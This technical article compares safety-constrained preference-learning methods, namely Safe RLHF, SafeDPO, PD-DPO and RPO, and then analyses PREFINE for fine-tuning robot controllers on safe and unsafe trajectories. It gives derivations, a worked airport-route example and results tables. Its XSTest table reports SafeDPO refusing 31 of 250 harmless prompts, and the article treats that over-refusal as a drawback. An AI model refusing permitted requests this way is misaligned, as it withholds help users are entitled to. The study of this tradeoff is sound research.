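Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and contrastive preference learning learn from a single ranking, so a rater who cares about performance and safety has to combine the two into one judgement. Researchers on language models met this problem early, because the most helpful answer can also be the most harmful. They made safety a separate quantity in two ways. Some learned a cost function and trained the model with reinforcement learning under a constraint. Others kept DPO's direct training on pairs and changed the pairs or the loss.

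Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to reach the airport in 20 minutes at rush hour. Answer A gives a detailed route that includes driving on the hard shoulder to pass the queue, while answer B suggests rebooking the flight because no safe route is that fast. Raters find A more helpful and B safer. Let A have a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and B a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, where a positive cost means unsafe. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta=1$, DPO on the helpfulness ranking alone would produce a model that gives the unsafe answer, A, 88% of the time.

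### Safe RLHF: a learned cost with an adjustable price

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions raised agreement between raters from 61.7% for a single overall preference to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety.

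Dai and colleagues trained two networks on these judgements. The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model $C$ uses the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Let $y_h$ be the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_s$ the safer one, with labels $\ell_h$ and $\ell_s$ equal to $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. Leaving out the prompt, the loss is

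$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\ell_h C(y_h)\big)+\log\sigma\big(\ell_s C(y_s)\big)\big].$$

The label terms locate the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which rankings alone cannot do. They amount to comparing each answer with an imaginary one on the boundary, with a cost of 0. In the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of the boundary but ranked only 74.5% of pairs correctly.

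Dai and colleagues constrained the model's average cost, requiring $\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$, where $d$ is a safety allowance the designer chooses. They considered the ideal, a cost of 0 or less for every answer, too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Training alternates between using proximal policy optimisation to improve the model on the combined score $R-\lambda C$ and updating the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$.

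In the airport example, the combined scores are $2-\lambda$ for A and $\lambda$ for B. If every prompt were like this one and $d=0$, training would settle at $\lambda=1$, where the scores are equal and the model gives each answer half the time. B's negative cost then cancels A's positive cost, so the average cost is 0 and the constraint holds even though half the answers send drivers down the hard shoulder. Setting $d=0.8$ would reduce A's share of the answers to 10%.

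Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of fine-tuning on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned only by imitating example answers. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the researchers' own evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. The moving multiplier seems to have mattered, because none of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. The very high and very low weights improved one at the expense of the other.

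Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning that uses both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. Gong and colleagues later adapted Safe RLHF as a baseline for control.

### SafeDPO: safety labels that reorder the pairs

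Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, went back to the strict requirement that every answer be safe. They replaced the reward with

$$r_c(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe,}\\ -\infty & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

DPO's formula for the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r_c/\beta}$. This factor is 0 for an unsafe answer, so the best policy never produces one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a safe answer is then preferred to an unsafe one with probability 1, however helpful the unsafe one is.

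Training starts from pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places. Ordinary DPO then runs on the resulting pairs.

The 2025 version of the paper kept pairs of unsafe answers, ordered by helpfulness, which trains the model to favour the more helpful of two harmful answers. In the final version, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) discard these pairs. That fits the derivation better, since two rewards of $-\infty$ cannot be ranked.

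SafeDPO therefore needs neither numerical costs nor harmlessness rankings. Its derivation uses a cost function only to define the safety label, and training never uses the function's values. *PREFINE* (Verma et al.) states that SafeDPO depends on explicit cost signals, which is true only if a yes-or-no safety label counts as one. The *PREFINE* benchmark sorts trajectories into safe and unsafe sets, which is the same kind of information.

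In the airport example, SafeDPO swaps the pair so that B becomes the preferred answer. The best policy then never gives A, and still wouldn't if A were only just unsafe or ten times as helpful.

The one extra hyperparameter is a safety margin $\Delta\ge 0$. With $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio of an answer, as before, and $\tilde y_w$ and $\tilde y_l$ for the preferred and rejected answers after any swap, the loss becomes

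$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,\tilde y_w)-h_\theta(x,\tilde y_l)]-m\Delta\big)\Big],$$

where $m$ is 1 if the rejected answer is unsafe and 0 if both answers are safe. The margin keeps training from easing off too early. Suppose the implicit reward of a safe answer already exceeds that of an unsafe one by 3. Without a margin, the pair's pull on the model has dropped to about 5% of its maximum. With $\Delta=10$ it is still at 99.9%.

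Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the best policy, because the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is already infinite and subtracting 10 from it makes no difference. But real training stops at a finite gap, so the margin has an effect in practice. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the proportion of harmless answers stayed high for every margin from 0 to 20, while a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

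The derivation assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reference model gives safe answers with at least some fixed, positive probability on every prompt. The second condition is mild for a chatbot, which can always decline to answer. The proofs apply to the optimum of the objective, not to a network trained on a finite dataset. They also assume that the labels are correct, and a safe answer mislabelled as unsafe gets the full penalty.

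Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs from a dataset published by the Safe RLHF group. Safe RLHF's cost model rated about 97% of SafeDPO's answers harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. A separate test, XSTest, has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. The table counts partial refusals as refusals.

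| Method | Refusals of harmless prompts (%) | Harmless answers to harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0 | 14.5 |
| DPO on helpfulness, pairs with an unsafe winner deleted | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0 | 81.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

Deleting the pairs in which the unsafe answer was preferred barely helped, but swapping the two answers in those pairs was very effective. A model apparently has to learn from the bad examples, not just stop copying them, which is a reason to doubt that filtering alone will be enough for controllers. The drawback was that SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8.

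Five human annotators who scored answers to 100 questions from the dataset also found a loss of helpfulness. The model before safety training scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. SafeDPO scored 0.943 and 0.499, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 0.932 and 0.497. Some of this loss is desirable, because the lost helpfulness included help with dangerous requests. GPT-4, however, rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, and Kim and colleagues suspect that its helpfulness ratings favour safer answers.

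### Primal-dual DPO: a multiplier without a reward model

SafeDPO treats a slightly unsafe answer the same as a very unsafe one. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) returns to the constraint on average cost, which accounts for degrees of harm, but keeps DPO's direct training. Its method, PD-DPO, needs comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

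It begins with standard DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. The resulting policy $\pi_r$ supplies an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

Next comes the cost. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ for the combined score $r-\lambda c$ satisfies the usual identity:

$$r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

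DPO cannot use this directly, because nobody has ranked answers by $r-\lambda c$. Du and colleagues solve the identity for the cost instead:

$$c(x,y)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\beta\log Z(x)\Big].$$

This expression goes into the Bradley–Terry model for the harmlessness comparisons, with the implicit reward of $\pi_r$ in place of $r$. The normalising terms cancel as they do in DPO. The original reference policy cancels too, and a little algebra reduces Du and colleagues' loss to

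$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s|x)}{\pi_r(y_s|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h|x)}{\pi_r(y_h|x)}\Big]\Big)\Big].$$

This is ordinary DPO on the harmlessness comparisons, with the helpful model $\pi_r$ as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A larger multiplier $\lambda$ acts like a smaller $\beta$ and lets the safety comparisons move the model further. With a fixed multiplier, the method closely resembles the earlier SACPO, which Kim and colleagues describe as training directly on reward data and then directly on safety data.

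PD-DPO uses the airport pair twice, with A as the winner in the helpfulness stage and B as the winner in the safety stage. The helpfulness stage raises A to 88%. The safety stage brings it down to 50% with $\lambda=1$, 12% with $\lambda=2$ and 2% with $\lambda=3$. Safe RLHF has the same optima for the same multipliers. These PD-DPO figures depend on raters disagreeing as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with 88% calling A more harmful. If every rater calls A more harmful, the loss keeps pushing A towards zero at any multiplier.

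The full algorithm also learns the multiplier. After each round of training, the current model answers a sample of prompts, and several people say whether each answer is safe. If three out of four call an answer unsafe, its estimated cost is the log-odds, $\log 3\approx 1.1$. The average over all sampled answers, $\tilde c_k$, updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\text{the value of }\lambda_k+\eta\,\tilde c_k\text{, kept between }0\text{ and }2\rho .$$

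Here $\eta$ is a step size and $\rho$ is a constant that the designer must know in advance. The safety stage then runs again with the new multiplier. After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns one of its $K$ policies at random.

Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this policy comes close to the best achievable reward and exceeds the cost threshold by only a small amount. Part of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Another part depends on how many answers people rate, and the rest depends on how well the comparisons cover the answers that the best policy and the trained policies would give. The proof requires that some policy stays strictly under the threshold. It also treats a policy as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and answer, and Du and colleagues leave parameterised policies, such as neural networks,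 to future work. The guarantee is about average cost, so it would not rule out the half-dangerous airport model.

The PD-DPO experiments use a simpler algorithm than the one in the proof. One version fixes the multiplier $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with $\lambda=2$ and adjusts $\lambda$ using Safe RLHF's published cost model instead of human ratings. PD-DPO itself trains only two models, but this adaptive version also relies on a cost model trained by others.

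On the Safe RLHF test prompts, Du and colleagues report that the versions with $\lambda$ of 2, 3 and 4 beat almost every other method, including SafeDPO. Safe RLHF's final model did better, but it needed eight large graphics cards to train, while fixed-multiplier PD-DPO needed one. The comparison with SafeDPO is not quite like for like, because they left out the supervised training that SafeDPO uses before the preference stage.

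They also report that adapting the multiplier improved the results considerably in under an hour, but their numbers are hard to reconcile with this. The fixed version with $\lambda=3$ scores 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness. For the adaptive version at their chosen threshold, they report lower scores of −3.05 and −9.96, using the same test set and scoring models.

### From one answer to a thousand actions

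All three methods assign rewards, costs and labels to a single answer to a single prompt. Dai and colleagues list being restricted to single-turn conversations as a limitation of Safe RLHF. In control, an episode contains hundreds of actions, and each one affects the states that follow. Applying SafeDPO's swap to whole episodes would penalise harmless actions along with the dangerous ones, as contrastive preference learning does with segments.

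Labelling single actions does not solve this, because the cost threshold applies to the whole episode. If the runner may exceed the speed limit on 40 steps, a fast step is acceptable as the tenth violation but not as the forty-first. The controller cannot distinguish the two cases because its inputs do not include a count of past violations.

SafeDPO's assumption that a safe option always exists is also much stronger for a physical machine than for a chatbot, which can decline any prompt. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a stationary lorry may have no safe action left because of a mistake made several seconds earlier. A reward of $-\infty$ for every unsafe outcome then gives all the remaining actions the same value, although braking is clearly better than accelerating.

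The error bound that PD-DPO guarantees grows with the number of possible prompts and answers, which is finite for text of limited length but infinite for torques and steering angles. Du and colleagues' second algorithm does not depend on how well the existing comparisons cover the possible answers, but only because it encourages the model to try unfamiliar answers and collects new comparisons.

Testing a chatbot carries little risk, since raters can read a harmful answer before any user sees it. Updating PD-DPO's multiplier in the same way for a controller would require running a policy that is not yet safe and counting its violations. Offline training rules that out, so the number of violations can only be estimated from recordings of other policies.

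## PREFINE: how a trained controller is fine-tuned on safe and unsafe trajectories

In PREFINE, Verma and colleagues start with a reference policy that earns a high reward but breaks the cost limit. They fine-tune it using only two small sets of recorded trajectories, 100 that stayed under the cost threshold and 20 that did not. Training does not estimate the policy's violations, fit a cost function, update a Lagrange multiplier or run the policy in the environment.

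The fine-tuned policy should earn the same expected return as the reference policy, and its expected cost should not exceed the threshold:

$$\bar R(\pi_\theta)=\bar R(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \bar C(\pi_\theta)\le\kappa .$$

The aim in a constrained Markov decision process is to find the highest return available under the cost threshold, whereas the goal here is for the policy to keep the return it already has. Sometimes no policy can both keep that return and stay under the threshold. A half cheetah that sprints at top speed, for example, has to give up about half its reward to obey the speed limit. Verma and colleagues say that keeping the reward takes priority over minimising the cost. The loss that PREFINE minimises includes neither condition, so both are aims that the method does not guarantee.

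### The reference policy and the 120 recordings

For their experiments, Verma and colleagues trained the reference policy by behaviour cloning on the high-return trajectories in a DSRL dataset, regardless of their safety cost. PREFINE could also use a policy trained by reinforcement learning, as long as its action probabilities are differentiable.

Verma and colleagues sort the dataset by total cost and draw the 100 preferred trajectories from the high-return part of the safe group. They draw the 20 non-preferred trajectories, which cover a range of returns, from a pool of 100 unsafe trajectories selected by cost. They keep the unsafe set small because recordings of dangerous driving are hard to collect in practice.

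On the half cheetah, the preferred trajectories exceed the speed limit on an average of 23 of their 1,000 steps, and the non-preferred ones on 222. The average trajectory in each set is clear of the threshold, whether it is 30, 40 or 50, so these labels are probably easier to learn from than a person's judgments of borderline trajectories. Some of the published figures for Bullet Safety Gym look unreliable. The preferred and non-preferred trajectories for CarRun have the same mean cost, 34.84, which is impossible if a threshold separated them.

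### One comparison in every recorded state

For control, direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two actions in the same state, but a recorded trajectory contains only one for each state. The designer could borrow the second action from the nearest state in the opposite set of trajectories. But the half cheetah's state consists of 17 numbers, so exact matches are rare, and 20 unsafe trajectories contain few close ones. An action borrowed from a roughly similar state may make no sense in the original state.

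PREFINE instead samples a counterfactual action from the current policy in the recorded state. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that offline preference methods commonly need paired trajectories and therefore cannot evaluate actions outside the data. PREFINE includes such actions in its loss, although nobody has judged them.

Training repeats four steps:

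1. Draw equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories.
2. In every state of a safe trajectory, sample an action from the current policy. The recorded action is the winner, $a^+$, and the sampled action is the loser, $a^-$.
3. In every state of an unsafe trajectory, sample an action in the same way. This time the sampled action is the winner and the recorded action is the loser.
4. Compute the loss over all the triples $(s,a^+,a^-)$ and take one gradient step. The reference policy stays frozen.

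Verma and colleagues run 500,000 training iterations, during which the counterfactual actions change along with the policy. They argue that this makes the contrasts harder, and so more informative, as the policy improves.

The algorithm compares each recorded action with the action the policy itself outputs for the same state, and never compares a safe trajectory with an unsafe one. Because both actions are for the same state, their log-ratios share a normalising term, which cancels as in ordinary DPO.

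The drawback is that each label describes a whole trajectory, but the loss applies it to every action separately. On the half cheetah, the average unsafe trajectory is within the speed limit on 778 of its 1,000 steps, yet the loss treats all 1,000 actions as worse than the policy's alternatives. In a safe trajectory, it treats even the actions that led to the 23 fast steps as better than the alternatives. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that safe trajectories can contain unsafe actions, and they rely on the loss's imitation term to limit the damage.

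### The loss

With $h_\theta(s,a)$ again standing for the log-ratio of an action, each comparison depends on the gap

$$\Delta=h_\theta(s,a^+)-h_\theta(s,a^-).$$

With $D_p$ for the preferred set and $D_n$ for the non-preferred set, the loss is $\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_p+\mathcal{L}_n$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_p=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+)\sim D_p,\ a^-\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^+|s)\big],$$

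$$\mathcal{L}_n=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^-)\sim D_n,\ a^+\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

Both parts contain the DPO loss for a single state. $\mathcal{L}_p$ also contains the imitation term, which is behaviour cloning on the safe trajectories with a fixed weight $\lambda$ (not a Lagrange multiplier). Verma and colleagues use $\lambda=1.6$ and $\beta=0.05$ for the Safety Gymnasium tasks, and $\lambda=1.0$ and $\beta=0.2$ for Bullet Safety Gym.

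Suppose fine-tuning has made a safe recorded action 20% more probable than it was under the reference policy, and the sampled action 10% less probable. The log-ratios are 0.182 and −0.105, so $\Delta$ is about 0.288. With $\beta=0.05$, the DPO part of the loss is 0.686, barely below its starting value of 0.693. A 73% preference would require the policy to shift the odds between the two actions by a factor of almost 500 million. At this setting, the DPO part therefore keeps pushing the two actions' probabilities apart with nearly constant strength, however well the policy already separates them.

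### Regularised preference optimisation

Verma and colleagues took the combination of DPO and imitation from regularised preference optimisation (RPO), a method for language models. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed RPO in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* to stop DPO from making the preferred answers less probable. In their example, which resembles Hejna and colleagues' case of three actions, the only comparison is one in which answer a is preferred to b. A policy that always gives a then has the same DPO loss as one that gives a half the time and an unrated answer c the other half. With an imitation term, $-\log\pi(a)$, added to the loss, only the policy that always gives a minimises it.

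The imitation term follows from a cautious training objective. Many reward functions fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and the policy should hold up even if an unfavourable one is true. Liu, Lu and colleagues therefore let an adversary choose the reward function $r$. The adversary wants a function that fits the comparisons, meaning a low misfit $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$, but also one that makes the policy look no better than a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

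$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Big\{\mathcal{L}_D(r)+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ is an answer from $\pi$, $y_0$ is an answer from the baseline policy, and $\eta$ sets how much the second aim counts.

Under some regularity conditions, the maximum and the minimum can change places. For a fixed reward function, the best policy $\pi_r$ then brings $r(x,y)$ minus the divergence penalty to $\beta\log Z(x)$ on average, as in the derivation of DPO. DPO's formula for the reward also gives

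$$-r(x,y_0)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_0|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0|x)}-\beta\log Z(x).$$

When the two are added, the normalising terms cancel. What remains is $-\beta\log\pi_r(y_0|x)$ plus a constant, and writing the misfit in terms of the policy turns it into the DPO loss. The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_0|x)\big].$$

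Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the policy's shortfall against any competing policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The comparisons need to cover only the answers that the competing policy gives. In experiments with two series of chat models of about 7 billion parameters, RPO kept the preferred answers markedly more probable than DPO did. RPO's advantage was small when GPT-4 judged the answers: it chose RPO's over DPO's in 56% of cases in one series and 54% in the other, on 150 examples each.

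Verma and colleagues call PREFINE's loss functionally identical to RPO's, with $\lambda$ in place of $\eta\beta$. The formulas do have the same structure, but RPO's proof assumes that somebody judged both answers in each pair according to the Bradley–Terry model, whereas one action in every PREFINE pair is new and unjudged. The proof therefore doesn't apply to PREFINE, and Verma and colleagues say they adopt only RPO's structure and test its benefits by experiment.

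The weight $\eta$ is also much larger in PREFINE. Its settings correspond to $\eta=\lambda/\beta$, which is 32 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 in Bullet Safety Gym, while Liu, Lu and colleagues used $\eta=0.005$ for those chat models.

### What the first update does

Verma and colleagues do not work out how these weights affect training, but a short calculation from their loss gives the average first update.

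Before the first step, the policy equals the reference policy, so $\Delta=0$ for every comparison. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which equals $-\beta/2$ at that point. Each comparison therefore raises the log-probability of the winner with weight $\beta/2$ and lowers that of the loser with the same weight. For the sampled actions, these pushes average out to nothing:

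$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big]=\int\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a|s)\,da=\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

In other words, a policy can't make all of its own actions more probable at once, since the probabilities must still add up to 1. Only the recorded actions are left, and the average first step has the direction

$$\Big(\lambda+\frac{\beta}{2}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_p}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_n}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big].$$

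In Safety Gymnasium, safe recorded actions have a weight of 1.625 and unsafe ones a weight of −0.025, a ratio of 65 to 1. In Bullet Safety Gym, the weights are 1.1 and −0.1, or 11 to 1. The imbalance per trajectory is a fifth as large, because each of the 20 unsafe trajectories is sampled five times as often as each of the 100 safe ones. PREFINE therefore begins as something close to behaviour cloning on the safe trajectories, applied to a policy that can already do the task.

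For RPO with $\eta=0.005$, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.01 to 1 between preferred and rejected answers. RPO is therefore mostly preference learning with a slight correction from imitation, and PREFINE is the reverse. Verma and colleagues arrived at PREFINE's balance by tuning. The values they tried also included $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=0.95$, which together would give weights nearly equal in size, 0.575 and −0.475.

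The size of each update depends on both the weights and how far the recorded action is from what the policy does. For a policy that outputs an average torque with a fixed spread around it, the gradient is proportional to the distance between the recorded torque and the average. For example, the average might be 0.5 while, in two nearly identical states, a safe trajectory contains a torque of 0.4 and an unsafe one a torque of 0.9. With the Safety Gymnasium weights, the safe action pulls the average down with a strength of 1.625 × 0.1 = 0.163, and the unsafe action pushes it down with 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.010. If the safe torque were 0.49, its pull would be only 0.016, much closer to the unsafe action's 0.010.

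The pull weakens in the same way as the policy learns to copy the safe actions. If the weights stay roughly constant, the average torque in the first example settles at 0.392, just beyond the safe action. With the Bullet Safety Gym weights, it settles at 0.35.

Without the imitation term, the safe and unsafe actions have equal weights, and their effects add up to a constant push away from the unsafe action. This push moves the average past 0.4 and keeps lowering it until the log-ratios are large enough for the logistic function to weaken the push. That may be why the policy's return collapsed when Verma and colleagues removed the term.

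The torque example requires safe and unsafe trajectories to pass through similar states. Verma and colleagues report an overlap of roughly 70% between the two sets, but they measured it after using UMAP to compress the states into fewer dimensions. States that are close together after compression may still be far apart in the original 17 dimensions.

The policy in the experiments is a variational autoencoder, which is also more complicated than an average with a fixed spread. This network draws a random code and decodes it into an action, so it can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state. The probability of an action is then an integral over all possible codes, and programs usually compute a lower bound instead. The terms for the sampled actions cancel exactly with true probabilities but only approximately with a bound.

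### Where the imitation term pulls the policy

The imitation term raises the probability of the actions in the safe trajectories, and a policy that clones those trajectories minimises it, whatever the reference policy does. Verma and colleagues describe the term as an anchor to the reference policy that preserves its high-reward behaviour, but such an anchor would take its target actions from the reference policy. In RPO, the baseline can be either the preferred answers or the initial model's answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues also chose the preferred answers.

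The difference matters more in the experiments than in PREFINE's problem statement, which assumes that the reference policy produced the safe trajectories. Under that assumption, imitation would keep the policy's good episodes and drop the rest. The trajectories in the experiments come from DSRL, which pools the recordings of many policies.

The reference policy also appears in the log-ratios, but it has little influence there. For small values of $\beta\Delta$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is approximately $\frac12-\frac{\beta\Delta}{4}$. Substituting this into the gradient shows that, after the first step, the sampled actions act on average like a penalty of $\beta^2/4$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, in the states of each set. The coefficient $\beta^2/4$ is about 0.0006 in Safety Gymnasium and 0.01 in Bullet Safety Gym, compared with imitation weights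 of 1.6 and 1.0.

How much reward a controller keeps after PREFINE should therefore depend mainly on the returns of the safe trajectories. The table shows mean returns for five of the 12 tasks that Verma and colleagues used.

| Task | Preferred (safe) trajectories | Non-preferred (unsafe) trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,617 | 1,157 |
| Half cheetah | 2,416 | 2,418 |
| Ant | 2,485 | 2,668 |
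| DroneRun | 387 | 481 |
| BallRun | 276 | 1,022 |

On the half cheetah, the safe trajectories earn as much as the unsafe ones, so imitating them should reduce reward very little. On BallRun, they earn about a quarter as much, and PREFINE lost more of its reference policy's normalised reward there than on any other task. The unsafe trajectories only roughly indicate what the reference policy earns, because Verma and colleagues chose them to span a range of returns. Still, choosing safe trajectories with high returns probably accounts for much of the reward that PREFINE preserves, so a designer whose only safe recordings are slow should expect a slow controller.

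Similarly, the cost threshold $\kappa$ affects how the trajectories are sorted but does not appear in the loss. Training does not check whether the policy has reached the threshold or how far away it is. A designer who wants a different threshold must sort the data and train again.

### When the sampled action is the safer one

PREFINE assumes that the policy's action is worse than a recorded action from a safe trajectory and better than one from an unsafe trajectory. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, if the driver in an unsafe trajectory brakes for a pedestrian when the current policy would accelerate, the loss favors accelerating over braking.

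Such errors should be common early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference policy. On the half cheetah, the reference policy has a normalised cost of 8.01. With thresholds of 30, 40 and 50, that means it exceeds the speed limit on roughly 300 steps per episode, compared with 222 for the average unsafe recording. The actions treated as safer therefore come from a policy that speeds more often than the unsafe recordings.

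Verma and colleagues require only that the counterfactual actions be worse or better in expected cost over a whole trajectory, and they concede that the imitation term reduces but does not eliminate the resulting noise. They also tried to measure the noise during the first 200,000 training steps on two tasks, counting a mismatch whenever the recorded and counterfactual trajectories had different safe-or-unsafe labels. For comparison, they tested a mixed method that takes the action from the nearest recorded state and uses the policy when no match is available. The table gives approximate mismatch rates for the first and last quarters of those 200,000 steps.

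| Task | Actions sampled from the policy | Nearest recorded actions, with the policy as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 70% → 62% | 90% → 75% |
| Walker | 54% → 38% | 75% → 60% |

Verma and colleagues take the lower mismatch rates as evidence that sampling from the policy gives cleaner labels. Their definition of a mismatch does not support this, because a valid comparison needs two actions with different labels. A safe recorded action is a meaningful winner only if the alternative is unsafe. Under that definition, the table would favour the nearest-action method. If a mismatch instead means a comparison with the wrong winner, sampling from the policy is cleaner, but 62% of the half-cheetah comparisons are still wrong in the last quarter, more than if the winners were chosen at random.

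It is also unclear how they determined the cost of the counterfactual trajectories. A counterfactual trajectory combines the recorded states with newly sampled actions. No robot could follow it, because a different action would normally lead to a different next state.

Wrong labels on the sampled actions may do less harm than these rates suggest. By the calculation above, the sampled actions have no average effect on the first step and only a small one later, whether the loss counts them as winners or losers, so mislabeling them mostly makes individual steps noisier. The labels on the recorded actions matter far more, especially those on the 100 safe trajectories. But the same calculation implies that the counterfactual actions, which Verma and colleagues present as the new idea in PREFINE, contribute little to what the policy learns at the published settings.

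## PREFINE: how much safety it gained and how much reward it lost

On average over 12 tasks, PREFINE reduced the normalised cost of the controllers it fine-tuned, a measure of their unsafe behaviour, by 94% and their normalised reward by 26%. Verma and colleagues do not state these averages, which are calculated from the paper's task-by-task results. The loss of reward ranged from none for an ant to more than half for a rolling ball.

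### The tasks and the competing methods

Seven of the tasks come from Safety Gymnasium: the five speed-limited runners and the point-robot and car versions of the easier goal task. The other five come from Bullet Safety Gym: Run and Circle tasks for a ball and a car, and a Run task for a drone. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit (*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving clockwise around a track and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region (*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

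Verma and colleagues say they used only 12 of DSRL's 38 tasks because their computing power was limited, and that they included all five runners because those simulate faster. They left out all nine driving tasks, although careful driving is their main example of something people find easier to compare than to score.

They trained for cost thresholds of 30, 40 and 50. For each threshold they drew five different samples of 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories, and they averaged the results over these samples, five random seeds and 100 test episodes per evaluation. They compared PREFINE with four other methods:

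- Behaviour cloning copies the safe trajectories and ignores the unsafe ones.
- Bradley–Terry preference learning starts from the same reference policy as PREFINE but has no imitation term. The paper abbreviates it to PPL, although it is not the policy-labelled method of Cho and colleagues. One passage describes it as learning directly from preferences and another as learning a reward model, so the exact algorithm is unclear.
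- SafeDICE is an imitation method that corrects a mixed set of recordings for the unsafe behaviour in it.
- CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning) is an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a cost model and penalises unsafe actions as if they were absent from the data.

Verma and colleagues tuned PREFINE's two weights for each group of tasks but ran the other methods with settings from their original papers, which favours PREFINE in the comparison.

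### Reward and cost on each task

The table compares the reference policy with the policy that PREFINE made from it. The last column divides the second reward by the first.

| Task | Reference policy: reward / cost | PREFINE: reward / cost | Normalised reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.93 / 8.04 | 0.93 / 0.13 | 100% |
| Half cheetah | 0.99 / 8.01 | 0.86 / 0.15 | 87% |
| Hopper | 0.93 / 8.24 | 0.66 / 0.33 | 71% |
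| Swimmer | 0.94 / 6.34 | 0.62 / 0.36 | 66% |
| Walker | 0.93 / 9.81 | 0.75 / 0.03 | 81% |
| CarGoal | 0.44 / 3.69 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 86% |
| PointGoal | 0.64 / 2.82 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 63% |
| BallCircle | 0.89 / 3.73 | 0.71 / 0.35 | 80% |
| BallRun | 0.95 / 3.88 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 43% |
| CarCircle | 0.97 / 4.58 | 0.54 / 1.23 | 56% |
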